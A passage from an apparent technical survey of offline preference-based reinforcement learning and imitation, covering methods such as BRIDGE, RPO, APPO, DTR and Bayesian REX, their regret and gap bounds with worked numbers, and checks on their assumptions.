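Macuglia and colleagues use the demonstrations differently, to narrow the set of policies instead of the set of rewards. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, clones the expert and fits a transition model P̂ to the same trajectories. It then keeps every policy whose trajectories under P̂ are close, in Hellinger distance, to those of the cloned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this ball contains the expert if its radius is

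α/√n + (β/√n) · ( 1 + √( H ( 1 + 2α/(γ_min √n) ) ) ),

where α = √(4|S| log(2|A|/δ)) and β = √(4|S|²|A| log(2nH/δ)). The radius shrinks like 1/√n once n is large.

The quantity γ_min is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits any part of the process. The model is accurate in the parts the expert visits often, but the cloned policy may visit the rarer parts more often than the expert does. The factor 1 + 2α/(γ_min √n) accounts for this, and stays large until the demonstrations include even the expert's rarest behaviour many times.

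The constants are also large. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 20, δ = 0.05 and γ_min = 0.01, the radius is about 28 for 10,000 demonstrations. Two distributions can be at most √2 apart in Hellinger distance, so the ball excludes no policy until there are roughly a million demonstrations.

In the second stage, preferences arrive online. In each of T rounds, BRIDGE picks two policies from the ball that differ in ways it is still uncertain about, obtains a trajectory from each and asks which is better. It then updates the reward weights and the transition model. The theorem bounds the regret, which adds up over the rounds how far the two policies fall short of the best one on average:

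R_T ≤ Õ( √T · √( log(1 + T/n) ) + √T / √(n γ_min) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those, with T = 1,000 and γ_min = 0.01, the bound falls from about 81 for 100 demonstrations to about 13 for 10,000. In simulated tasks with discrete and continuous control, Macuglia and colleagues report lower regret than behaviour cloning or online preference learning alone.

For a fixed T, the regret bound goes to zero as n grows, provided the expert is optimal. If it isn't, more demonstrations shrink the ball around a suboptimal policy and eventually exclude the best one.

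BRIDGE's guarantee depends on choosing new policies to compare after seeing earlier answers, so it is not fully offline. A fully offline learner could use the first stage by applying the worst-case rule only to policies in the ball. If the ball contains the expert, the comparator argument bounds the expert gap as before, but Macuglia and colleagues do not prove a theorem for this combination.

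## Turning the minimax problem into a training procedure

The expert rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case gap over the confidence set 𝓡_ζ. If rewards are linear in known features, the log-likelihood L(r) is concave in the weights, so the set is convex and standard solvers can find the worst reward for a given policy. With neural networks, L(r) is generally not concave in the weights. Checking whether one network belongs to the set only requires computing L(r) on the N labels, but finding the worst network means searching millions of weights, and gradient methods may stop at a reward that is not the worst. If they do, the policy looks safer than it is. The search also has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

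Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Zhan and colleagues' method for unknown dynamics nests three such optimisations, over policies, rewards and transition models. The uncertainty penalties in the theory behind Sim-OPRL are no easier to compute, since each requires finding the two members of a confidence set that differ most.

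### A price in place of a limit

Jia avoids the search by moving the constraint into the objective, a step called Lagrangian relaxation:

π̂ = argmin over π of max over r in 𝓡 of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ L(r) ].

The multiplier λ replaces the slack ζ. The slack allows any reward within ζ of the best fit without penalty and excludes all others. With the multiplier, a reward that widens the gap instead incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of log-likelihood it loses. A very large λ leaves only the best-fitting reward, while with a very small λ the labels barely constrain the reward model.

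In the earlier example with five candidates for x, the reward difference between A and B, x = −1 fell short of the best fit by 23.9 and x = 0 by 1.9. Suppose the expert always writes B and the policy under test always writes A, so the gap is −x. With λ = 0.01, x = −1 has the highest score, 1 − 0.01 × 23.9 = 0.76, even though the confidence set excluded it by a wide margin. With λ = 0.1, x = 0 has the highest score, −0.19, and it is also the worst case in the confidence set.

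For a fixed policy and a convex reward class, every ζ has a matching λ that gives the same worst case. But the matching λ changes with the policy, and Jia uses one λ throughout. Neural reward classes are also not convex. Jia's theorem covers the constrained problem, so it does not apply directly to the version Jia trains.

### What remains of the bound

A similar bound does hold for the relaxed problem if λ is well chosen. The comparator argument works as before, except that r* only has to be in the reward class. If the learner knows the expert's behaviour exactly, then for any π̄ in Π

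J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ max over r in 𝓡 of [ J(π_E, r − r*) − J(π̄, r − r*) + λ( L(r) − L(r*) ) ].

Let x now be the root-mean-square error of r on the labelled pairs, and write ℓ for log(|𝓡|/δ). The first two terms add up to at most Cx, where C is the coverage coefficient. The likelihood argument for confidence sets shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, L(r) − L(r*) is at most 2ℓ − Nx²/κ² for every r. Therefore

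gap ≤ max over x of [ Cx − λNx²/κ² ] + 2λℓ = C²κ²/(4λN) + 2λℓ.

The first term is the harm that a wrong reward can cause at a given λ, and it falls as λ rises. The second allows for wrong rewards that fit the labels better than r* by chance. The sum is smallest at λ = Cκ/√(8Nℓ), where it equals Cκ√(2ℓ/N). The confidence set gave Cκ√(3ℓ/N), so the relaxation has the same rate.

λ is hard to choose because its best value depends on C, which depends on the unknown best policy when π̄ = π*. With κ = 9.5, ℓ = 9.9, N = 10,000 and C = 1, the best λ is about 0.011 and the bound is 0.42. Two natural defaults are adding the gap to the summed log-likelihood with equal weight (λ = 1), which gives a bound of about 20, and adding it to the average log-likelihood (λ = 1/N), which gives about 23. Neither bound is informative, since no gap can exceed 2 in this example. Setting λ as though C were 1 makes the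 bound proportional to (C² + 1)/2 instead of C.

The relaxation also weakens the guarantee of never doing worse than the reference. Even when the learner knows the expert exactly, the relaxed rule guarantees only that the expert gap is at most λℓ, which is about 0.11 with the best λ above.

### Training the reward and the policy in turn

Jia starts from a student model already trained on the teacher's answers, then alternates between updating the reward model and updating the student. The teacher and the student each answer a batch of prompts. A gradient step on the reward model raises the teacher's average reward relative to the student's, as well as the likelihood of the preference labels. A gradient step on the student then shifts it towards answers with higher reward, with a limit on how far each answer's probability can move in one update.

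The reward model therefore learns to reward the ways the teacher's answers still differ from the student's, within what the labels make plausible. If the student writes shorter answers than the teacher and the labels don't rule out a preference for length, the reward model can reward length until the student's answers are as long as the teacher's.

Training two neural networks with alternating gradient steps does not guarantee that the optimisation error ε_opt is small, since the updates can cycle instead of converging. A developer also has no practical way to measure ε_opt, because that would require the search over rewards that the method was designed to avoid.

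### How the game becomes two supervised losses

For text, the reward model can disappear altogether. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, study a policy that answers a prompt x with a single action a, the whole text. Their rule is

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r of { η [ J(π, r) − J(π_b, r) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ] + loss(r) }.

Here π_b is a baseline policy that serves as the reference distribution, and loss(r) is the average negative log-likelihood, −L(r)/N. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model at the start of training. If the baseline is the expert, the objective is Jia's relaxed rule with λ = 1/(ηN), plus the KL term.

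The derivation starts by swapping the order, so that the reward is chosen first and the policy second. For a fixed reward, the best policy has a known formula,

π_r(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The value of this policy, including the KL penalty, is the average of β log Z_r(x). Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log( π_r(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + β log Z_r(x).

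Every reward thus corresponds to a policy, and the learner can search over policies directly. Subtracting the baseline's reward from β log Z_r(x) leaves −β log( π_r(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) ), averaged over baseline answers. In the preference loss, both answers have the same prompt, so Z_r(x) cancels from the reward difference. Dropping a constant, the whole problem becomes

minimise over π: ηβ · E[ −log π(a | x) ] + preference loss(π), with a drawn from the baseline.

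The expectation is the ordinary supervised loss on baseline answers. The preference loss is that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the labels with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

For the swap to hold, Liu and colleagues require the reward class to be compact and the objective to be convex-like in the reward. Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weighting of them, some reward in the class gives an objective no larger than the weighted average of theirs, whatever the policy. Linear classes with bounded weights satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. The policy class must also contain π_r for every reward considered.

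### What the theorem for RPO costs

With β = 1/√N and η of order √(ℓ/N), Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to any comparator π̄ that the data cover is at most

[ √6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √ℓ + 4 E[ KL(π̄‖π_ref) ] ] / (4√N),

where rewards lie between 0 and R and ℓ uses a covering number in place of |𝓡|. The coefficient C appears squared for the reason given above: the formula for η does not use C. Their constant (1 + e^R)² is larger than the curvature constant by a factor of e^R. For R = 2, C = 1, ℓ = 9.9 and N = 10,000, the first part of the bound is 2.7, which is more than the largest possible loss of 2. Using κ = 9.5 instead, in both η and the bound, reduces it to about 0.37.

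The KL term can be large for long texts. Suppose the comparator always gives the same 200-token answer, to which π_ref assigns a probability of e^(−200), or about 0.37 per token. The KL divergence is then 200, which adds 2 to the bound at N = 10,000. The guarantee is much stronger for comparators that spread their probability over answers that are already likely under π_ref.

The guarantee also extends to a new distribution of prompts. If no prompt is more than k times as common in deployment as in training, the bound on the loss relative to the best policy grows by a factor of at most k.

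### What this implies for mixing imitation with preferences

Developers often add an imitation loss to a preference loss because it stabilises training. The derivation gives a worst-case justification for this. If the baseline is the expert, the imitation term is behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, and minimising the sum solves a version of the expert rule.

The imitation term matters most for answers that the preference labels don't cover. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers a to b. The preference loss depends only on the ratio of π(a) to π(b), so any policy with π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0 minimises it, even one that writes c half of the time. Adding −log π(a) to the loss makes the learner always write a.

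With many noisy labels comparing a and b, the preference loss determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of c. Imitating an expert who never writes c then brings that probability to zero, whatever mixture of a and b the expert uses. Changing β alone can't do this because β only scales each labelled pair's contribution to the gradient of the preference loss, while the imitation term adds a component in a new direction.

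The joint likelihood described earlier also adds an imitation loss to a preference loss, but there each new demonstration counts as further evidence about the reward. In RPO, the imitation loss is an average whose weight ηβ does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so more demonstrations only make the baseline more accurate. In theory, ηβ should shrink like 1/N relative to the average preference loss as the number of labels N grows.

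In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the labelled pairs as the baseline answers, so the imitation term needs no separate expert demonstrations. They trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each. RPO won 56% of the comparisons with DPO in one series and 54% in the other. The standard error for 150 comparisons is about 4 points, so neither result on its own clearly shows that RPO is better. Scores on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, rose from 7.28 with DPO to 7.38 with RPO in one series and from 7.69 to 7.92 in the other. The probability of the preferred answers, which tends to fall during DPO training, stayed notably higher with RPO.

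### APPO: penalising distance from the best fit

The reduction to two losses relies on the policy choosing a whole answer at once in a known environment. Kang and Oh address longer tasks with unknown dynamics. They too set a policy against a reward, but warn that adding the likelihood loss without a suitable multiplier gives no guarantee. Their algorithm, APPO, penalises a reward for disagreeing with the best fit r̂ on recorded trajectories:

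D(r) = E | [ r(τ_0) − r(τ_1) ] − [ r̂(τ_0) − r̂(τ_1) ] |,

where τ_0 and τ_1 both come from the recorded behaviour μ. Computing D needs no labels, so a large unlabelled dataset can supply the pairs. The policy maximises the smallest value over r of J(π, r) − J(μ, r) + λD(r).

To see why this works, take known dynamics first, and let C_tr be the per-trajectory ratio between the comparator π̄ and μ. Replacing r̂ by another reward r can lower the comparator's advantage over μ by at most C_tr D(r). If λ is at least C_tr, the penalty always makes up for this, and the comparator's worst-case score is simply its advantage under r̂. The learned policy's worst-case score is at least as high, and it is at most that policy's true advantage plus λD(r*). Combining these facts,

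J(π̄, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ (λ + C_tr) D(r*).

The best fit is close to r* on the labelled pairs, so if those pairs also come from μ, D(r*) is at most κ√(2ℓ/N) with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is linear in C_tr, and setting λ to twice the required value raises the bound by only half. The argument fails if λ is below C_tr, so the developer still needs an upper limit on the coverage of a policy that nobody has seen.

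For unknown dynamics, APPO replaces the reward with a value function f, which gives the total reward expected after each action if the agent then follows π. The advantage over the recorded behaviour can be written as

J(π, r) − J(μ, r) = Σ_h E over μ of [ f_h(s_h, π) − f_h(s_h, a_h) ],

where f_h(s_h, π) is the average of f_h over the actions that π would choose. The right-hand side uses only recorded states, so the learner doesn't have to simulate π. The reward at a step is f_h(s, a) minus the expected value of the next state, which an estimated transition model supplies. In each of T rounds, the algorithm finds the value function that makes the current policy look worst after the penalty, and then multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηf), with η now a step size.

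Kang and Oh prove that the average of the T policies has an optimality gap of at most order

C_tr κ √( H log(|𝓡|/δ) / N ) + RH √( max{ HT log(H|F|/δ), log(H|𝒫|/δ) } / N_u ) + RH √( log|A| / T ),

where 𝓡 is the class of rewards for a single step, F is the class of value functions, |A| is the number of actions and N_u is the number of unlabelled pairs. The label requirement matches that of Zhan and colleagues. The price of an easier computation is more unlabelled data, with N_u growing like R⁴H⁵/ε⁴ instead of R²H²/ε². For R = 1, H = 20 and a gap of ε = 0.1, and ignoring logarithms and coverage factors, these are 32 billion and 40,000.

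The experiments test a version that the theorem does not cover, which replaces the transition model with the recorded next state. When transitions are random, this adds noise inside the absolute value, which inflates the penalty even for the true reward.

### How far APPO falls short of training on the true reward

Kang and Oh tested APPO on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, where the true reward is known. A program compared segments of 25 steps by their true total reward and called them equal if the totals differed by no more than 12.5. The table gives success rates in per cent with 500 labels. The first column is a policy that an established offline method trained on the true reward, and the second is the same method with a reward model fitted to the labels:

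| Task | True reward | Fitted reward | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 88 | 10 | 54 |
| Button press behind a wall | 56 | 0 | 64 |
| Box close | 93 | 29 | 18 |
| Dial turn | 75 | 61 | 81 |
| Sweep | 98 | 87 | 27 |
| Sweep into a hole | 79 | 28 | 24 |
| Drawer open | 100 | 98 | 88 |
| Lever pull | 98 | 79 | 76 |
| Average | 86 | 49 | 54 |

APPO falls 32 points short of the policy trained on the true reward. On two tasks it outperforms that policy, which shows that the comparison also reflects how well each algorithm plans. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raises APPO's average only to 56. If label error caused the whole shortfall and shrank like 1/√N, the shortfall would have dropped to about 23 points, so something other than the number of labels probably accounts for much of it.

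Results on individual tasks also differ widely from the average. APPO gains 44 points over the fitted reward on the button task and loses 60 on sweeping. It used the same multiplier for all tasks, equivalent to a λ of about 33, although the theory ties λ to a coverage ratio that can differ greatly between tasks.

### Staying close to recorded trajectories with high returns

Offline methods can stitch trajectories, combining the beginning of one recorded trajectory with the end of another. Stitching lets a policy outperform every trajectory in the data, but it also creates more ways for errors in the reward to do harm. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small deterministic process. From state s_1, the recorded trajectories go through s_3 to s_5 or through s_4 to s_6. Another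 trajectory starts elsewhere and goes from s_4 to s_5. The fitted reward for the step from s_4 to s_5 is 3, but its true value is 2. A value-based planner therefore chooses the stitched route from s_1 through s_4 to s_5, although the recorded route through s_3 has a higher true return.

Their method, DTR, adds an imitation loss that favours recorded behaviour. The policy is a decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the preceding steps and the return still to be earned. Asked for a high return from s_1, such a model follows the better of the two recorded routes. The training loss is

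imitation loss − λ(t) · average estimated value of the policy's actions,

and λ(t) rises steadily from zero during training. The policy first copies the recorded trajectories and later receives more encouragement to improve on them.

The imitation term resembles the one in RPO, but the recorded trajectories need not come from an expert. The fitted reward determines which trajectories count as high-return, so the same errors can affect which ones the model is trained to follow. DTR reduces these errors by training several reward models, rescaling each one's outputs and averaging them. Averaging is not pessimistic, because higher estimates from the other models can offset a low estimate from one. Tu and colleagues bound the loss for policies extracted from recorded trajectories, but the algorithm they analyse first builds a likelihood confidence set. DTR's training replaces that step with the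 average.

### Guarding against a family of reward models

Another option is to train K reward models r_1, …, r_K and choose the policy that maximises the smallest advantage over the baseline across these models. The minimum is easy to compute when K is small. Because the return is linear in the reward, no weighted average of the models can give a policy a lower advantage than the worst single model does. If r* is one of these averages, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, apart from any optimisation error.

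That condition is hard to check. In the earlier bandit, a single lucky label showed C beating B. Every model trained on that label may give C a high reward, and then every weighted average of the models does too. The confidence set also included low rewards for C, whereas a list contains only the rewards that training found. Models trained on different resamples of the data disagree more, but their averages are not guaranteed to include r*.

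*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al.) combines such a family with the correspondence between rewards and policies. Its method, reward model distillation, trains the policy so that the difference in β log(π/π_ref) between two answers matches the difference in their rewards under an explicit reward model. A single label in which a beats b then no longer drives π(b) to zero, provided that reward difference is finite.

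Suppose the reward family includes all weighted averages of its members, the baseline is π_ref, and there is no preference loss. By the calculation behind RPO, the value left for each reward r after choosing the best policy is β KL(π_ref‖π_r). The pessimistic, or minimax, policy is therefore the one closest to π_ref in this divergence among the policies π_r for rewards in the family. The more these rewards differ, the closer the learned policy can stay to π_ref.

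### Jia's distillation experiments

Jia tested the relaxed minimax rule with GPT-4 as the teacher and Llama-2-7B as the student. The training data contained 100,000 prompts with GPT-4 answers and some additional GPT-4 data modelled on standard benchmarks. For the preference data, several Llama 2 and Qwen2 models wrote answers, and GPT-4 rated each from 1 to 10. The higher-rated answer in each pair became the preferred one. The reward model was a single trainable layer on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B.

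An online version continued for up to five rounds, adding 1,000 pairs per round. Each pair contained a teacher answer and a current student answer, and Jia assumed that the teacher's answer won. These labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, under which a student as good as the teacher would win half the time.

The scores are average accuracies on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, over three random seeds. In best-of-N, the student imitates whichever of ten teacher answers the reward model scores highest. The fit-first method trains a reward model on the preferences and then optimises the student against it, with an imitation loss added:

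| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 49.7 |
| Best-of-N | 50.6 |
| Fit-first, offline | 49.9 |
| Minimax, offline | 53.6 |
| Fit-first, online | 51.9 |
| Minimax, five online rounds | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 teacher | 83.2 |

The fit-first method is the most informative comparison because, like the minimax method, it combines preferences with imitation. Offline, the fit-first method barely improved on imitation alone, while the minimax method gained almost four points. Jia attributes the difference to robustness when the test questions differ from the training data. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two methods also differ in how they train the reward model and the policy.

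The offline gain was much smaller for a stronger student. Qwen2-7B scored 63.7 before any distillation, 63.6 with imitation alone, 64.0 with offline minimax and 64.7 with best-of-N. On grade-school mathematics, offline minimax lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 74.7. Five online rounds raised the average to 67.0. With the weaker Qwen2-1.5B, offline minimax improved on imitation by 3.4 points, close to the result for Llama 2. GPT-4 and Llama 2 both date from 2023, so the Qwen2-7B result may better indicate how much offline training would improve today's small models.

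The theorem's bound applies to return under r*, the reward behind GPT-4's ratings, not to benchmark accuracy. Those ratings also covered helpfulness, depth and creativity, so a student could improve on either measure without improving on the other. The benchmark scores also don't give an optimality gap, because nobody knows how well the best possible 7-billion-parameter student would do. A direct test would need a task with a known reward, like those Kang and Oh use, and expert demonstrations, which their experiments leave out.

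## Testing the assumptions behind a stated bound

A developer given a bound on the expert gap has to judge whether its assumptions hold for the data behind it. When an assumption fails, the proof usually breaks at one step, which can often be repaired by adding a term to the bound. The examples below start from the earlier case with 10,000 labels, 1,000 candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and total rewards between −1 and 1. In that case κ was 9.5, and the error in reward differences was at most 0.52.

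### A true reward outside the class

If r* is not in 𝓡, it may fit the labels better than r̂, the best fit in 𝓡, and the confidence set may exclude every reward close to r*.

Suppose some reward r̃ in the class misjudges the difference between any two trajectories by at most ε_r. Markov's inequality, applied to the likelihood ratio between r* and r̃, shows that adding about Nε_r²/4 to the slack keeps r̃ in the set. The comparator argument then works with r̃ in place of r*. As N grows, the bound on the gap approaches

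C κ ε_r / √2 + (C + 1) ε_r

instead of zero. With C = 1 and ε_r = 0.1, this is about 0.87, which is more than the sampling error from 10,000 labels.

When the class is too small, predicted win rates don't match observed ones. In the earlier example, where the true difference was 3 but the class allowed at most 1, the fitted model gives A a 73% chance of winning, but A wins 95% of the time. If a richer class predicts new labels clearly better, the original class was too small.

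### Corrupted labels and inconsistent labellers

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to inspect the dataset and alter up to a fraction ε of the pairs, by flipping labels or changing trajectories. Their learner uses a trimmed likelihood, repeatedly dropping the fraction ε of labels that the current reward fits worst and refitting the reward to the rest. It also enlarges the confidence set so that, for rewards linear in d features at each step, the average log-likelihood may fall short of the best fit by an extra 6εH√d.

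A simpler calculation shows why this extra slack does not shrink with more data. If total rewards lie between −B and B, altering one pair changes the difference in log-likelihood between r and r* by at most 4B. Keeping r* in the set therefore takes an extra slack of 4BεN, and the error bound becomes

κ √( 3 log(|𝓡|/δ) / N + 8Bε ).

If 1% of the pairs are corrupt, the slack rises from 9.9 to about 410 and the error bound rises from 0.52 to 2.7. No error can exceed 4, so the bound is then much less informative, and adding more labels barely lowers it.

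The gap bounds of Mandal and colleagues grow almost linearly in ε if the data cover every feature direction, and like √ε or ε^(1/4) under weaker coverage conditions. These bounds are useful for showing how the gap scales with ε, but not for estimating its size. With d = 10, H = 20, ε = 0.01 and a coverage ratio of 1, and ignoring constants, one term of the ε^(1/4) bound is at least 1,600, although no two returns can differ by more than about 126. The same result requires about 9 trillion pairs, and the learner must know ε in advance.

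Careless labellers can distort the learned reward even without an attacker. Suppose a labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model but answers at random in 10% of comparisons. A true reward difference of 5 then produces a win rate of 94.4%, from which the learner infers a difference of only 2.8. A true difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.89. The learner may therefore accept one fault worth 5 to avoid four faults worth 1 each.

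A labeller who is equally inconsistent everywhere is less of a problem. If the labeller prefers τ_1 to τ_0 with probability σ(β(r*(τ_1) − r*(τ_0))), the reward learned from the labels estimates βr*, which ranks policies in the same order as r*. The true gap is then at most the stated bound divided by β.

Random labels produce too many upsets in comparisons where the model predicts a nearly certain winner. Among 1,000 pairs with a predicted win rate of 99%, about 10 upsets are normal, but 50 would be too many. Cycles are another warning sign. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward values all three equally and predicts 50% for each pair. Neither check may detect an attacker who consistently favours long answers, because a reward for length fits the corrupted labels well.

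### Annotators and experts with different goals

The expert rule's guarantee does not require the expert to share the annotators' goals. It compares the two policies under r*, the annotators' reward, whatever the expert was trying to achieve. However, a learner that treats the demonstrations as evidence about r* may wrongly exclude it. The guarantee also changes for a user who judges policies by the expert's own reward r_E:

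J(π_E, r_E) − J(π̂, r_E) ≤ stated bound + D,

where D is the most that r_E and r* can disagree about the difference between two trajectories.

Suppose the expert values a thorough answer at 1 and a short one at 0.5, while the annotators value the thorough answer at 0.5 and the short one at 1. The expert writes thorough answers, but with enough labels the learner switches to short ones. The expert gap is then −0.5 under the annotators' reward and 0.5 under the expert's. D is 1 here, which accounts for the whole difference between the two gaps.

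A mismatch of this kind makes the demonstrations score poorly under rewards that fit the preferences, but the same thing happens when the expert shares the annotators' goals and doesn't know about a better answer. To tell these two cases apart, the developer can ask the expert to label some of the annotators' pairs. An expert who shares the annotators' goals should mostly agree with their labels, even for answers the expert would not have thought of.

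### An expert the learner cannot copy

A human driver can read a police officer's hand gestures, but a self-driving car may not be able to. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners whose policy class does not contain the expert. When the dynamics are known, they prove that a method that compares every pair of policies in Π satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

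expert gap ≤ 3/(1 − γ) · min over π in Π of ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + sampling error,

where d_π and d_E are the state-action frequencies of π and the expert. The sampling error shrinks with more demonstrations, but the first term does not. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest distance of 0.01, the first term is 3. The closest policy itself loses at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1, so choosing a policy without knowing the reward may multiply the unavoidable loss by six.

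The expert rule's bound for this case adds a reward-error term to the closest policy's shortfall. Accurate preference labels shrink that term.

Comparing every pair of policies is impossible when the policies are neural networks, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that trains policies starting from states in the demonstrations. Its misspecification term is Hε_Π, where H is the horizon and ε_Π measures how far the policies in Π fall short of the best possible improvement at the expert's states, under the least favourable reward. This term is linear in H only if ε_Π stays bounded as H grows. The algorithm also has to act in the environment, so an offline learner could use it only with known or estimated dynamics.

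If the network is too small to represent the expert's policy, the cloned policy keeps making the same mistakes on the training demonstrations as n grows, and a larger network makes fewer. A larger network does not help if the learner lacks information that the expert had.

### Pairs that depend on each other

The proof multiplies the likelihood ratios of N pairs, assuming the pairs are independent. This assumption fails if, for example, annotators rank four answers at a time and the dataset records all six resulting pairs, because one misreading can affect several labels.

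Suppose the pairs come in independent groups of m. Taking one pair from each group gives m datasets of N/m independent pairs. Applying the proof to each of them and adding up the results gives

error ≤ κ √( 3m log( m|𝓡|/δ ) / N ).

With m = 6, the error bound rises from 0.52 to about 1.4. The developer can test for dependence by holding out whole groups instead of single pairs. If predictions are much worse when whole groups are held out, the pairs carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

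### Checks to run and what they miss

The simplest check is to fit the reward to some of the preference pairs and compute the likelihood it assigns to the labels on the rest. Having several people label the same pair also measures the disagreement that no reward could explain. But the held-out pairs also come from μ0 and μ1, so good predictions on them do not show that the reward is right about other trajectories. The check also does not detect a bias that affects every labeller equally.

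Another check is to recompute the policy for a range of slacks ζ. Guarding against 1% corruption took a slack of about 410. If the policy is the same at every slack from 10 to 410, corruption on that scale does not affect the choice of policy. If it changes between 10 and 20, the choice may depend on a few labels. This check does not measure how many labels are corrupt, and no slack can add a reward missing from the class.

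The developer can also search the confidence set for the largest and smallest values of Ĵ_E(r) − J(π̂, r). If r* is in the set, the largest value plus the sampling error of the demonstrations bounds the expert gap without requiring κ or C. But for neural networks the search is incomplete, and networks that start training with almost no weight on an unseen feature may all assign similar rewards to it without any evidence.

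Simulation can test the whole method, but it can't show how real labellers behave. The developer picks a known reward, generates artificial labels for the real pairs, trains a policy and measures its true gap. In 200 repetitions with δ = 0.05, the true gap should exceed the bound about 10 times at most. The developer can then repeat the test with flipped labels or a different expert reward to see which violated assumptions affect the bound most.

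All of these checks can miss a reward error that changes the returns of both trajectories in every labelled pair by the same amount, because it leaves the probability of every label unchanged, including the held-out ones. Suppose a robot passes equally close to people in both trajectories of every pair. The labels then contain no information about whether it should keep its distance. A developer who thinks of this can simulate labels from two rewards that differ only in how they weight distance to people. The labels have the same distribution under both rewards, so the learner cannot adapt to the difference. If nobody lists distance as a feature, the search over linear rewards will miss the error as well.

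### Value at risk

The bounds so far treat all rewards in the confidence set alike. A Bayesian learner instead weights each reward by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under that reward. A policy's loss depends on the reward, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution over losses. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number v such that the loss is at most v with posterior probability at least α.

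Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely rewards, and a policy's losses under them are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 3. The mean loss is 0.52, and the worst-case loss is 3. The value at risk is 0.4 at the 80% level and 0.9 at the 90% level. If the largest loss were 30 instead of 3, the 90% value at risk would still be 0.9. The 90% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the losses over the worst 10% of the posterior, so it would rise from 3 to 30.

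*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses value at risk to bound the optimality gap of any policy from demonstrations alone. It assumes that the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the best return achievable after that action and c measures the demonstrator's reliability. The algorithm samples rewards from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each and sorts the losses. With 1,000 independent samples, it takes the 961st smallest loss as a 95% confidence bound on the 95% value at risk. This confidence level covers only the random sampling of rewards, so it differs from the 1 − δ in earlier theorems.

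They tested the method in 200 random grid worlds and compared it with a bound from Syed and Schapire's theory. The table shows the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true loss:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 |

The value-at-risk bound held in 98% of cases. The older bound was uninformative because no loss in these worlds can exceed 10. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the Bayesian bound from one. But the test suited the Bayesian method, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random from the set over which their prior was uniform, and the demonstrators were optimal, matching the assumption behind the high value of c. The older bound needs no prior. When demonstrators acted at random 20% of the time, setting c to 50 often gave bounds below the true loss,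 although values up to 10 worked well.

With a single demonstration in a driving simulator, the value-at-risk bound ranked a careful driver above one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature matching ranked the careful driver last, because that driver kept to the right-hand lane and the demonstrator did not.

### Bayesian REX and an untested direction

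Computing the best policy for every sampled reward is too slow for complex tasks. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using preferences between demonstrations. Its method, Bayesian REX, trains a neural network to extract features, then samples only the weights of the last layer, using a Bradley–Terry likelihood. With 66 preferences, it draws 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. Policies trained on the average sampled reward outperformed the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout, the policy scored 391 on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

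The 66 preferences are all the pairs among 12 demonstrations, ranked by their true scores. The likelihood treats these preferences as independent and noisy, but they are neither because they all come from one exact ranking, so the posterior probabilities may be inaccurate.

The method also gives lower bounds on a policy's return. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for 99,994 steps and scored zero, yet it had the highest predicted mean return, at 102.5. Its predicted return at the 5th percentile of the posterior was −1,557, which showed that the high mean was misleading.

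In Breakout, the same percentile was misleading:

| Breakout policy | True score | 5th percentile at first | After two more ranked trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

The original demonstrations scored at most 32, so they contained little evidence about very good play or about refusing to play. Ranking one trajectory from each policy corrected both estimates. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) also develops a method that uses risk to choose the next query to the demonstrator, but such queries aren't possible when the datasets are fixed.

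### Optimising for average and bad cases

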